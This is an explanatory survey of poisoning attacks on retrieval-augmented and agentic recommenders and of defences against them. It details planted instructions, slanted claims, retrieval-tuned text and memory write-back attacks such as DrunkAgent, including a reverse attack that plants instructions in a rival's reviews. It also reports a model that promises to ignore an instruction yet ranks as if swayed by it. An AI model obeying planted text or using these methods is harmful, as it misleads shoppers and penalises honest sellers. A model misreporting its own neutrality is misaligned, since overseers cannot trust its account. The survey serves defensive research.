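# Defending retrieval-augmented and agentic recommenders against poisoned context and memory

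## What these recommenders read and who can write to it

Shops, streaming services and news sites use recommender systems to pick the few items a user is most likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. For most of their history, these systems worked mainly from numerical data on purchases, ratings and similarities between users, with product titles and descriptions as secondary inputs. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can instead read a request and a set of product texts and write a ranking. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes text as having shifted from a supporting signal to the main material of the recommendation.

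The people who profit from a recommendation write much of that text. Sellers used to manipulate recommenders with fake ratings and purchases, and defenders learned to look for odd patterns in the numbers. Now a seller can reword a product page, and the new wording takes effect the next time a model reads it, without retraining. Amazon reports that shoppers who use Rufus, its shopping assistant, are over 60% more likely to complete a purchase. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of how much now depends on the model's choice, though people who consult an assistant may already mean to buy.

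In a retrieval-augmented recommender, a language model ranks or describes items after reading texts the system fetched for the request. In an agentic recommender, the model also plans steps, uses tools such as web search, and keeps notes between requests. Poisoning means planting text in the retrieved material, tool results, or notes to change what the system recommends.

### One request, step by step

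Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant for wireless earbuds, and the assistant fetches ten products. The seller of one of them, item T, wants it to rank higher than it deserves. The seller writes T's description and runs a web page that the assistant may read and summarise into its notes about the user. The seller also wrote 4 of T's 20 reviews under other names. The other 16 reviews are honest. Four give T 2 stars, eight give it 3 and four give it 4, for an average of 3.0. If the seller's four reviews all give 5 stars, the average of all 20 rises to 3.4.

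The request starts with the query, which the system may extend with a profile of the user's past behaviour. A retriever then scores every product in the catalogue against this query. Some retrievers count shared words, while others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Either way, the wording of the product page affects the outcome before any language model ranks the products.

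Many systems then sort the retrieved items a second time. In the pipeline that Yin and colleagues built on Amazon product-search data, the retriever passed ten products to a reranker, a language model that reordered them. The top five went to the generator, the model that writes the answer, and the generator recommended three to the user.

Before the final ranking, the system assembles a prompt. *Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a simple concatenation of strings containing the operator's instructions, the user's features, and the features of both the items the user has interacted with and the candidates. The operator's sentence about how to rank and the seller's sentence about battery life therefore reach the model in one stream of text. Formatting may mark the boundary between them, but this only helps if the model treats the marked parts differently.

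How much of this a merchant can change depends on the platform, and researchers' assumptions differ. Yang, Xu and colleagues let the attacker rewrite both titles and descriptions, since merchants usually maintain both. *VirusCascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows changes only to the description, subject to the platform's normal review, and treats the title, category and tags as fixed. It also bars the attacker from writing reviews, to isolate the effect of the description. Real sellers are not bound by that restriction, which is why the seller of T has four reviews.

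### Memory and write-back

An agentic recommender reads a further kind of text: its own notes. Hao and colleagues give a formal account. Each user has a short-term memory, a few sentences on current preferences, and a long-term memory of earlier ones. In some designs each item has a memory too, which records what the item is and what its past buyers seemed to like. The ranking for user u at step t is then

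R(u,t) = f( M(u,t); the memories M(c,t) of all candidates c; Ω(u,t) )

where f is the language model, M(u,t) is the user's memory, and Ω is whatever else the system supplies, such as the purchase history.

After the user acts, the system compares the model's choice with what the user really did and gives the model this feedback. The model rewrites the memories in the light of it:

( M(u,t+1), M(i,t+1) ) = Φ( M(u,t), M(i,t), F(u,i,t) )

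Here i is the item, F is the feedback and Φ is the model's reflection step. Storing the result is the write-back. If a user buys T, the user's memory may now record a taste for the features that T's description advertises, and T's memory may record that buyers value them. When T is a candidate for the next shopper, the ranking is based partly on T's memory. In designs without item memory, one user's feedback can't reach another user this way, because the model reads the item's page and revises only the user's memory.

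General-purpose assistants keep memory in much the same way. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, models an agent that writes to memory at the end of each session and reads from it before the next. The record of a session includes every document the agent opened, so a passage planted in one of them can enter memory and shape an answer in a later session, when the attacker's page is no longer open. The attacker does not alter the user's request, the operator's instructions or the memory software. Earlier research often gave the attacker direct access to the memory store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises this as unrealistic because it would require the user's credentials. An attacker can corrupt tool inputs, such as the seller's web page, without them.

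Write-back also obscures where text came from. The seller's sentence enters as text on a stranger's web page and is saved as the assistant's note about its user, in the assistant's own words. Unless the system records provenance (who supplied the text, through which channel, and what the model derived from it), the assistant cannot later distinguish that note from one the user dictated. Users can also submit manipulative instructions unknowingly. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had hidden instructions in links and pre-filled prompts to bias AI assistants in their favour. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that aggressive writing and retrieval help agents with long tasks but also give poison more ways in, so limiting them involves a trade-off.

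| Text the model reads | Who writes it | Who is exposed to it | What the seller of T controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The operator | Every user | Nothing |
| Request | The user, or a link that fills it in | That user | Nothing |
| Title, tags, description | The merchant | Anyone for whom the item comes up | T's description |
| Reviews | Anyone with an account | Anyone for whom the item comes up | 4 of T's 20 |
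| Web pages | Anyone | Users whose assistant opens the page | One page |
| User memory | The model, from what it read and what the user did | That user, in later requests | One summary, by way of the page |
| Item memory, where it exists | The model, from many users' interactions | Any later user | Its starting text, by way of the description |

### Instructions, claims and text tuned for retrieval

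A planted instruction tells the model to do something, such as put a product first or save something to memory. A planted claim asserts something false or slanted, for instance that T won a test that never took place. The third kind of text is meant to influence only the retriever. It repeats the words that shoppers type or imitates pages that already score well, and it may contain no instructions or false claims.

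A planted instruction can make a model less likely to recommend a product, even when persuasive text makes the same model more likely to recommend it. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave several models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four documents concerned a little-known brand, Edifier, and Paeng altered one of them. With the original text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the Edifier product in its top two in 26% of trials. When Paeng added an instruction, the figure fell to 8%. When Paeng instead added emotional stories, signs that the text was up to date and an unfounded expert ranking, the figure rose to 70%.

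Defining which claims are an offence is also harder, because ordinary advertising consists of claims. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of ranking manipulation, includes attacks that must read as natural product copy and must not address the AI. Even truthful changes steer these systems. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites the ABxLab experiment, in which prices, ratings, product order and small textual nudges produced large, predictable shifts in what AI shoppers chose. A defence often cannot tell from the wording alone whether a claim is a lie, so it has to check who made the claim and whether independent sources agree.

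Altered pages must also get past the retriever. Yin and colleagues attacked products that ranked tenth, first by handing the altered page straight to the later stages, as earlier studies had done, and then by making it pass through the retriever as well. A fixed block of instructions did well in the first setting. In the second, it diluted the page's product information so much that the word-matching retriever kept only 50.5% of the altered pages and the embedding-based retriever kept 68%. The share of answers that recommended the target fell from 41% to 12% with the word-matching retriever and from 46% to 17.5% with the embedding-based one. When the attack text repeated the user's query, the retrievers kept 91% and 98.5% of the altered pages, and the attack's success rose slightly, from 44.5% to 48% with the word-matching retriever and from 54.5% to 59% with the embedding-based one.

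Each kind of text needs a different defense. The system must not obey instructions in item text, so developers can train the model to ignore them or design the system so that they can't trigger any action. For claims, the system has to weigh and compare sources. For text tuned for retrieval, it has to check what the retriever returns and why. A capable attacker will combine all three. For example, the seller of T could put an instruction on the web page, claims in the reviews and popular search terms in the description.

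### Poison-RAG and DrunkAgent

The first two attacks on these recommenders were published in 2025, one for each design. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) studied a retrieval-augmented film recommender using MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Their attacker tried to promote obscure films and demote popular ones by changing only the films' tags. Obscure films got tags typical of popular films, and popular films got tags typical of obscure ones, with each tag chosen to stay close in meaning to the film.

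Poison-RAG's attempt to demote popular films had a modest effect. Altering one tag per film cut popularity lift, a measure of how far the recommendations lean towards popular films, from 0.938 to 0.919. The attempt to promote obscure films mostly failed, and their coverage in the recommendations fell from 0.0073 to 0.0046. When the attacker drew on one pool of tags for the whole catalogue, popularity lift instead rose to 1.39 or more. The measured damage was small, so Poison-RAG is important for the vulnerability it identified.

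In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword about a tenth of a film's description, adding emotional language or phrases borrowed from similar films. The edits clearly moved rankings, but not reliably in the intended direction, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that such edits can promote or demote films at will. In the version of the system built on OpenAI's models, attempts at promotion improved the films' average rank in eight of nine comparisons, in one case from 7.0 to 4.7. In the version built on Sentence Transformer, an open embedding model, they did so in one of nine. Attempts to demote popular films raised them instead in 16 of 18 comparisons.

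*Get the Agents Drunk* presents DrunkAgent, an attack on a recommender's memory, and tests it on AgentCF and two of its variants. In AgentCF, a language-model agent with its own memory represents each user and each item. The attacker is a merchant who can edit one item's description and knows nothing of the system's internals. The merchant plants promotional text, refined beforehand against a stand-in recommender, along with instructions that take effect during write-back and stop the item's agent from learning from its interactions with users. An item's memory normally starts from its description and then changes to reflect what buyers think. Under the attack, the memory keeps the merchant's text, and the system continues to rank the item by it.

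Yang and colleagues ran the attacked recommenders on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than those in use now, and had them rank the target among ten candidates for about a hundred users per dataset. On music CDs, AgentCF ranked the target first for 5% of users before the attack and 40% after it. The share rose from 4% to 49% for the variant that also reads the user's purchase sequence, and from 5% to 31% for the one that retrieves from long-term memory. Paraphrasing the description, a common defence, did not stop the attack and in some cases strengthened it.

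DrunkAgent's original result mostly did not hold when Hao and colleagues compared it with VirusCascade, their own later attack, using GPT-4o-mini and 100 candidates. On CDs, the target reached the top 20 for 1% of AgentCF's users and 3% of the sequential variant's, whereas a random order would have put it there for 20%. Only the retrieval variant was still vulnerable, at 38%, although it had resisted best in the original study. A merchant's text can still interfere with what a system learns, as DrunkAgent showed, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

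### How to measure an attack and a defence

The exposure rate at K, or E@K, is the share of ordinary users who see the target item among their top K recommendations. If 100 people ask the assistant for earbuds, it shows each of them three products, and 60 of them see T, then E@3 is 0.60. E@K is hard to interpret without the size of the candidate list, because a top-three place is harder to reach among 100 products than among ten. Some papers call the same quantity the target's hit ratio, which is easy to confuse with the quality measure described below.

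The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. If the goal is a place in the top three, the two measures can coincide, but the goal may also be something no user sees, such as getting a false note into memory. Trials should cover the whole system. In the work by Yin and colleagues, the success rate of the fixed instruction block fell by more than half when the tests included the retriever.

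Recommendation quality tells whether the system still serves its users. The usual test hides the last item each user really chose and asks the system to find it among other candidates. The hit rate at K, HR@K, is the share of users for whom the hidden item comes up in the top K. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards a high position. With one hidden item at rank r, a user's score is

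1 / log2(r + 1) if r is at most K, and 0 otherwise

and NDCG@K is the average over users. Rank 1 scores 1, rank 3 scores 0.5 and rank 7 scores a third. These averages are poor alarms. In the film experiments with reworded descriptions, the edit that moved films from rank 7.0 to 4.7 lowered NDCG only from 0.181 to 0.175. An operator who watched quality alone would have seen almost nothing. Their use is in judging defences, since a filter that throws away useful text will show up here.

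The false-positive rate is the share of honest texts that a defence wrongly flags. If each of the ten earbuds has one description and 20 reviews, the assistant receives 210 texts, of which the seller of T wrote five. A detector with a false-positive rate of 3% would flag about six of the 205 honest texts on every request, which is more than the number of planted texts. People had a much higher false-positive rate in a test by Hao and colleagues, where 20 readers judged 19.3% of the untouched original descriptions to be manipulated, compared with 28.7% of DrunkAgent's.

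Latency, the time a defence adds between the request and the answer, depends on when the check runs. Inspecting a description when a merchant uploads it adds no delay for the shopper, but a second model call for each of 210 texts during the request could make the assistant too slow to use.

The last measure is how closely a defence returns the target to its clean baseline, the ranking the system gives when nobody has planted anything. A defence should correct both promotion and demotion, since Paeng's earbud trials produced both. The planted instruction raised the share of top-two lists containing the Edifier product from 17% to 40% in GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it from 54% to 8% in Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who knew this could plant instructions in a rival's reviews to make a cautious model demote the rival's product. Deleting the affected document doesn't fully restore the baseline either.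 When Paeng replaced it with a review of another brand, Opus recommended the Edifier product in 28% of trials, about half the clean figure, because the deleted document had also contained honest evidence in the product's favour.

Suppose T's clean E@3 is 0.10 and the attack raises it to 0.60. One defence brings it down to 0.15 and another to zero. The first is closer to the clean baseline, missing it by 0.05 rather than 0.10, although the second reduces exposure more. The second defence also lets any earbud seller make a competitor disappear from the recommendations.

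## Telling or training the model to ignore instructions in item text

A language model reads its prompt as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), so a sentence from item T's web page can influence the model just as the operator's ranking rule does. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compare this with early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices, so people who could imitate the tones made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate network, but common language models have no separate channel for instructions. Developers have instead tried to make the model treat some parts of the prompt differently from others.

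Chat models learn role tags, which mark whether a passage comes from the operator, the user or a tool such as web search. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models go by these tags. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the tags apart. Then they placed text written like a user's message inside tool tags. In four open models, the probe still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. The models were inferring the source of the text largely from its style.

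A model is more likely to obey a command that it misreads as user text. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages, varied the words around it, and ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file. The attack worked in 2% of attempts where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and in 70% where it scored the command as most like user text. They also suggest, but did not test, that an enthusiastic product page could make the model more enthusiastic about the product.

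Models that rank documents are open to the same confusion. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work by Qian and colleagues, who found that an instruction inside one candidate document could make a model rank it above the others. They studied models that compare two documents at a time, order a whole list, or pick the best of a set.

### Warnings in the system prompt

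The simplest defense is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in documents. Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the warning made almost no difference. Adding a few examples of how to handle such instructions cut the attack success rate below 5%, but they distrust that result because their examples resembled the attacks in the test.

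Reminders are not much more effective with later open models. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 86.5% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday requests with planted instructions, even with a reminder in the prompt.

A warning can make models more susceptible to planted claims. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, gave 12 models ten web pages for each of 225 products and replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one. The pages contained no instructions. The models recommended the invented brand in 42.7% of cases on average. Luo and Chen then told the models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and give weight to claims supported by several sources. The rate rose by 10.5 percentage points overall, by 24 points among the six closed models, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by about 3 points among the six open models.

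Luo and Chen think the warning made models attend to a name they would otherwise have ignored. As evidence, they report that turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the rate by 18 points in one model and 9 in another. The request for corroboration may also have helped the invented brand, because the three altered pages agreed with one another.

### Marking or encoding untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced at Microsoft in March 2024, changes the appearance of untrusted text and tells the model what the change means. It has three forms:

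- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol throughout the text, for example in place of every space.
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode.

On GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% when the model was summarising documents, and left it at 8% when the model was answering questions. With encoding, the rates were 0% for summarising and 1.8% for answering questions. Datamarking did not reduce accuracy on four standard language tasks. Encoding reduced accuracy sharply on GPT-3.5-Turbo but hardly at all on GPT-4, so Hines and colleagues recommend it only for the most capable models.

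An attacker who learns the symbols that mark item text can forge them. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against plain delimiters and suggest choosing a new random mark for each request. A mark of k characters from a set of N has N^k possible values, so five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million. If the system encodes item text with a simple letter-substitution cipher, an attacker can submit text that the cipher turns into a readable instruction.

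Random marks prevent forgery, but they can't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the marked text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that, for any marking that loses no information and any way of reacting to raw text, some possible model reacts to the marked text in exactly the same way. The protection therefore depends on an assumption about the particular model.

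Google's tests suggest that spotlighting may also work by making phrases that trigger obedience harder for the model to recognise, which is less reassuring than what its inventors hoped. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a mark every eight characters into emails. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of those phrases. Google expected the protection to be weak in some languages.

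Results on other models vary. *AgentShield* (2026) tested delimiter tags on four models and found that they helped only Llama 3.3. The tags had no effect on DeepSeek-V3 and raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini by 3.3 points. In the AlpacaFarm test, the attack success rate with delimiters was still 84.1%.

Another limit of spotlighting in a recommender is that it marks all item text alike. The five texts by the seller of T would carry the same mark as the 205 honest ones. The mark correctly signals that the model should not follow instructions in any of them, but it gives no basis for trusting some less than others. *PARSE* (2026) makes the same point about planted text that imitates the content of ordinary documents.

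An agent edits its own memory files, and marks or codes inside them would break those edits. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that persist in an agent's files, therefore used a wrapper that the software adds whenever the model reads a file, leaving the stored file unchanged.

### Training on a ranking of sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares the language model to an operating system that runs every program with full administrator rights. It proposes training the model to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The original ranking put the operator's system message first, the user second and tool output last. OpenAI later added a rank for application developers between system and user.

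Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule as a formula. Let B(0) be all possible responses, and let C(i) be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from the most privileged. Then

B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if some response satisfies both, and B(i) = B(i−1) otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranked source only where it doesn't conflict with higher-ranked ones, which can still let item text influence a recommender's ranking. Suppose the operator asks for three earbuds, the shopper has no particular preference, and T's web page contains an instruction to put T first. Putting T first is consistent with all three, so the rule, read literally, says the model should comply. The instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked source only if the operator has also said that item text may supply facts about a product but may not set its position.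 Developers generally intend the tool role to carry no authority, but an explicit rule leaves less to interpretation.

Guo and colleagues trained the behaviour with simple tasks, each with a privileged instruction, an empty slot for a conflicting one, and a short program that checks the response. A second model filled the slot, tried its text on the model in training, and revised it after seeing the result. The model in training earned a reward when its response passed the check. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions from 0.44 to 1.00. The internal test used a fixed set of attacks, many aimed at harmful actions such as sending malicious emails, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on rankings.

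In this kind of training, a model can score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals as failures. When they trained without these requests, the model's score for handling harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, although its robustness was slightly higher. Even with them, training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats from 0.71 to 0.66.

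Prompt warnings also became much less useful after training. With the original GPT-5-Mini, repeating the operator's instruction after the untrusted text improved robustness with little loss of capability. On the trained model, such additions improved robustness slightly but reduced capability more, and some reduced both. An operator who moves to a hardened model should therefore retest old warnings before keeping them.

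*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how system and user instructions relate before answering. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train its main models. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed its hardest direct-injection test one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Direct injection usually means an attack in the user's own message, so this result doesn't establish how the model handles instructions in item text.

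A model trained to prioritise text by its rank will do so even when the text is labelled with the wrong rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labelling is a security requirement, since training gives more influence to any text under a privileged tag. Agentic recommenders are exposed to mislabelling through their memory. In the agent that *After the Attacker Leaves* tested, the software copies the memory file into the system prompt. If an assistant built this way summarises T's web page into its memory file, the seller's sentence moves from the lowest rank to the highest.

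### Fine-tuning to ignore orders in data

*StruQ* (2024) uses a simpler scheme, with one channel for instructions and another for data. Its software separates them with reserved tokens that a user or seller cannot type, and a filter removes imitations of those tokens from the data. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples with instructions planted in the data, so that it learns to follow only those in the instruction channel.

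*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the two channels but trains on pairs of answers. Each example x combines a request, some data and an unrelated instruction planted in the data. The good answer, y_w, responds to the request, and the bad answer, y_l, responds to the planted instruction. Training minimises

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, then with β = 1 the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22. The model gains from both changes, whereas training on good answers alone would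 reward only the first.

SecAlign's developers first reported almost no loss of usefulness. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found a severe loss in agents. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, the share of ordinary tasks that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2% after SecAlign training. The training examples had always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In many agent tasks, the last instruction was the user's request, so the model returned nothing.

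Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data and used the model's own answers as training targets. The retrained model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original Llama. Only this Llama model became more useful than its original version, which often failed to issue a usable tool call. The retrained model also handled harmless imperatives better, which matters for product text full of advice such as "charge the earbuds before first use." When asked to reword imperative sentences without acting on them, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original.

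In their comparison with commercial models, GPT-5 almost never fell for attacks on AgentDojo (0.2%), but it followed the planted instruction in 52.6% of cases on SEP, which tests instructions embedded in ordinary text tasks. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro were 2.3% and 74.6%. An instruction to favour one pair of earbuds looks more like the harmless instructions in SEP than like an order to steal data, so a low attack rate on agent tests may be a poor guide to how well a model resists attempts to manipulate its rankings.

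Strong adaptive attacks, which rewrite the text until it passes, still defeat Meta-SecAlign, and Chen and colleagues state plainly that they have not solved the problem. Two successors train against harder attacks or with finer feedback:

- *SecOPD* (2026) has the model learn from detailed feedback on its own outputs. Under one strong adaptive attack on Qwen3.6-27B, it cut the attack success rate to 9.0%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.
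- *SecPO* (2026) has another model rewrite the planted instructions during training and keeps the versions that work best. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

Other methods put the boundary between instructions and data inside the model, where a seller's wording can't forge it. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word has a different numerical representation in data than in an instruction. *Semantic Overlays* marks untrusted text internally, and its attack success rate on AlpacaFarm was 0.5%, compared with more than 84% for reminders and delimiters. Both methods still need software to identify which text is untrusted.

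### The Injection Paradox

Most of these tests measure whether the model obeyed the planted instruction, but a model can refuse the instruction and still rank the item differently than it would have without it. Paeng's earbud trials put all 40 documents in the prompt and measured the ranking directly. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran 100 times in each condition, and the other five models ran 50 times. The instruction lengthened one of the four Edifier documents by about 10%.

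| Share of trials with Edifier in the top two | Original documents | Instruction added | Persuasion added | Both, plus a sensational opening and triple length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 24% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% | 0% |

The three GPT-5 models received the instruction together with extra text, and all of them promoted the brand. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 24% to 82%. By distance from the clean baseline, Opus did worse than even GPT-4o-mini, which obeyed the instruction. The instruction moved Opus's result by 46 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 23.

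Opus never refused to answer, but silently filled the places with better-known products from Apple, Samsung and Sony. Length was not the cause either, because Opus recommended the product in 66% of trials when Paeng tripled the document's length with honest Edifier reviews.

Paeng argues that the penalty spreads from the altered document to the whole brand. Opus recommended Edifier in 28% of trials when that document was removed, but in 0% when it was present with the combined manipulation. The combined manipulation also changed the document's length and tone, so the instruction alone gives a cleaner comparison. With only the instruction added, Opus recommended Edifier in 8% of trials, which is still well below 28% for 50 trials each. On Sonnet, both figures were 8%, so the evidence for a brand-wide penalty comes mainly from Opus.

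Results for other brands partly support the pattern. The combined manipulation of one Apple document cut Apple's share on Opus from 76% to 42%. When the manipulated document was Samsung's, Samsung's share fell from 34% to 20% on Opus, which could be chance, and rose on Sonnet. Edifier's share barely moved when the manipulated document was Apple's, which suggests that the manipulation did not make the models discount all 40 documents.

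The cause of the penalty is unsettled. Paeng attributes it to safety training that teaches Claude models to treat such instructions as violations, but Haiku had similar training and showed no drop. The model may treat the brand itself as less trustworthy, or only text that shares the brand's words, and these trials cannot distinguish between the two.

### Criteria, warnings and reasoning

Paeng tried to restore the ranking by changing the prompt, and ran 50 trials of each version on each model. All versions used the planted instruction alone.

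| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline, nothing planted | 54% | 26% |
| No defence | 8% | 8% |
| D1: general warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| D2: specific warning about planted instructions | 20% | 6% |
| D3: specific warning and a list of product criteria | 34% | 6% |
| D4: list of criteria only | 36% | 22% |
| D5: examples of handling a document with a planted instruction | 0% | 2% |
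| D6a: free reasoning before the ranking | 6% | 0% |
| D6b: a verdict on each document before the ranking | 4% | 0% |

On Opus, the list of criteria added 28 points and the specific warning added 12. Using both was no better than using the criteria alone. The list named noise cancelling, battery, codec (the format for sending sound to the earbuds), water resistance and price. D1 also asked the model to judge by objective specifications but did not name them, and it achieved little.

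A plausible explanation is that a warning tells the model what to disregard but not how to rank what remains, so distrust of the brand can affect the ranking. Named criteria give the model another basis for the decision. Paeng also describes Edifier's specifications as competitive, and every trial of the list used the poisoned documents, so some of the gain may come from criteria that would have favoured Edifier anyway. On Sonnet, 50 trials are too few to distinguish D4's 22% from the clean 26%, or to be confident that it is higher than 8%.

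D6b shows that a model can detect a planted instruction and still be influenced by it. Opus identified the instruction in every trial, and in 96% of trials it said it would ignore the instruction and neither reward nor punish the product, Edifier. It then recommended Edifier in only 4% of trials, compared with 72% when it reasoned about the original documents, so reasoning alone does not explain the low rate.

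The model writes the verdict and the promise before it ranks, and nothing forces the ranking to follow them. Writing the verdict may even have hurt the brand by strengthening its link to an attack. This is a conjecture, but it fits Luo and Chen's finding that caution led models to give more attention to an invented brand, although in that case the attention helped the brand. An operator can't treat a model's statement that it has ignored an instruction as evidence that the ranking is fair.

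### The reverse attack

The seller of T could use this penalty against a competitor by posting a review that contains an instruction to recommend the competitor's earbuds. A model like Opus would notice the instruction and drop the earbuds, even though their maker had done nothing wrong. The altered document in Paeng's trials was a blog review, which a rival could have written, and it made up 2.5% of the collection. The seller would want the model to detect the instruction, so better detection inside the model would not necessarily stop the attack.

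The penalty can deter cheating only if it falls on the person who planted the instruction. Normally only the merchant can edit a product description, so it is reasonable to distrust a merchant whose description contains an instruction. But anyone with an account can write a review, so penalizing a product for an instruction in a review could punish a merchant who did nothing wrong. Removing the planted sentence before the model reads it, and keeping the rest of the review, would avoid the penalty altogether.

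The attack can also backfire. On GPT-4o-mini, the same text would have helped the competitor, so the attacker has to know roughly which model will read it. The retriever must also select the page, and Yin and colleagues found that adding a block of instructions often pushed a product out of the results.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In Paeng's trials on Sonnet, persuasion alone promoted Edifier, while the instruction demoted it. Against models that react this way, a seller would do better to promote its own product with persuasion, and could use an obvious instruction to attack a rival's.

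The size of the danger in deployed systems is unknown. Paeng tested one product category in Korean, with documents placed directly in the prompt and no retrieval stage. The planted text repeated its instruction in three places, which Paeng did not test separately. No one appears to have published a replication on later models. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes an informal test with a hidden instruction on a page about a fictitious product. One assistant obeyed and three warned the user. Eleven of the twelve assistants were tested only once, and because the product was invented, it had no clean ranking against which to measure a drop. Operators can check their own model by ranking the same items with the original documents, with an instruction added to one document, and with that document removed.

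## Designing the system so that item text cannot give orders

A planted instruction can affect the ranking even when the model recognises it, as Paeng's trials showed. A system can avoid this problem if the model ranking the products never reads the instruction.

Developers can keep item text from giving orders through privilege separation, a technique from operating systems. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work from 2003 that split a program in two. A parent process held the sensitive powers, and the parts that dealt with outsiders could use them only through a narrow interface. In a system built on language models, one model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can return only restricted values, such as numbers. Another model plans and acts on those values without seeing the text. The literature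 calls them the quarantined and the privileged model, but "reader" and "planner" are plainer names. If developers instead train a model to resist instructions in the text, the model that makes the decisions still reads that text.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the rule that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they recommend narrower agents built from six patterns.

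| Pattern | How it works | What it would mean for a shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of tool calls and never sees the results | It can run the shop's search but can't compare what comes back |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Item text can't add a purchase, but can affect which item the assistant buys |
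| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted value, and a later step combines the values | A review affects only its own scores |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's output as named variables whose contents it can't see | It can show the user a summary that it has not read |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | The program can compare products, but only in ways the planner wrote down beforehand |
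| Context-minimisation | The system turns the user's request into a query, then deletes the request from the prompt | A request that a link filled in can't affect the wording of the answer |

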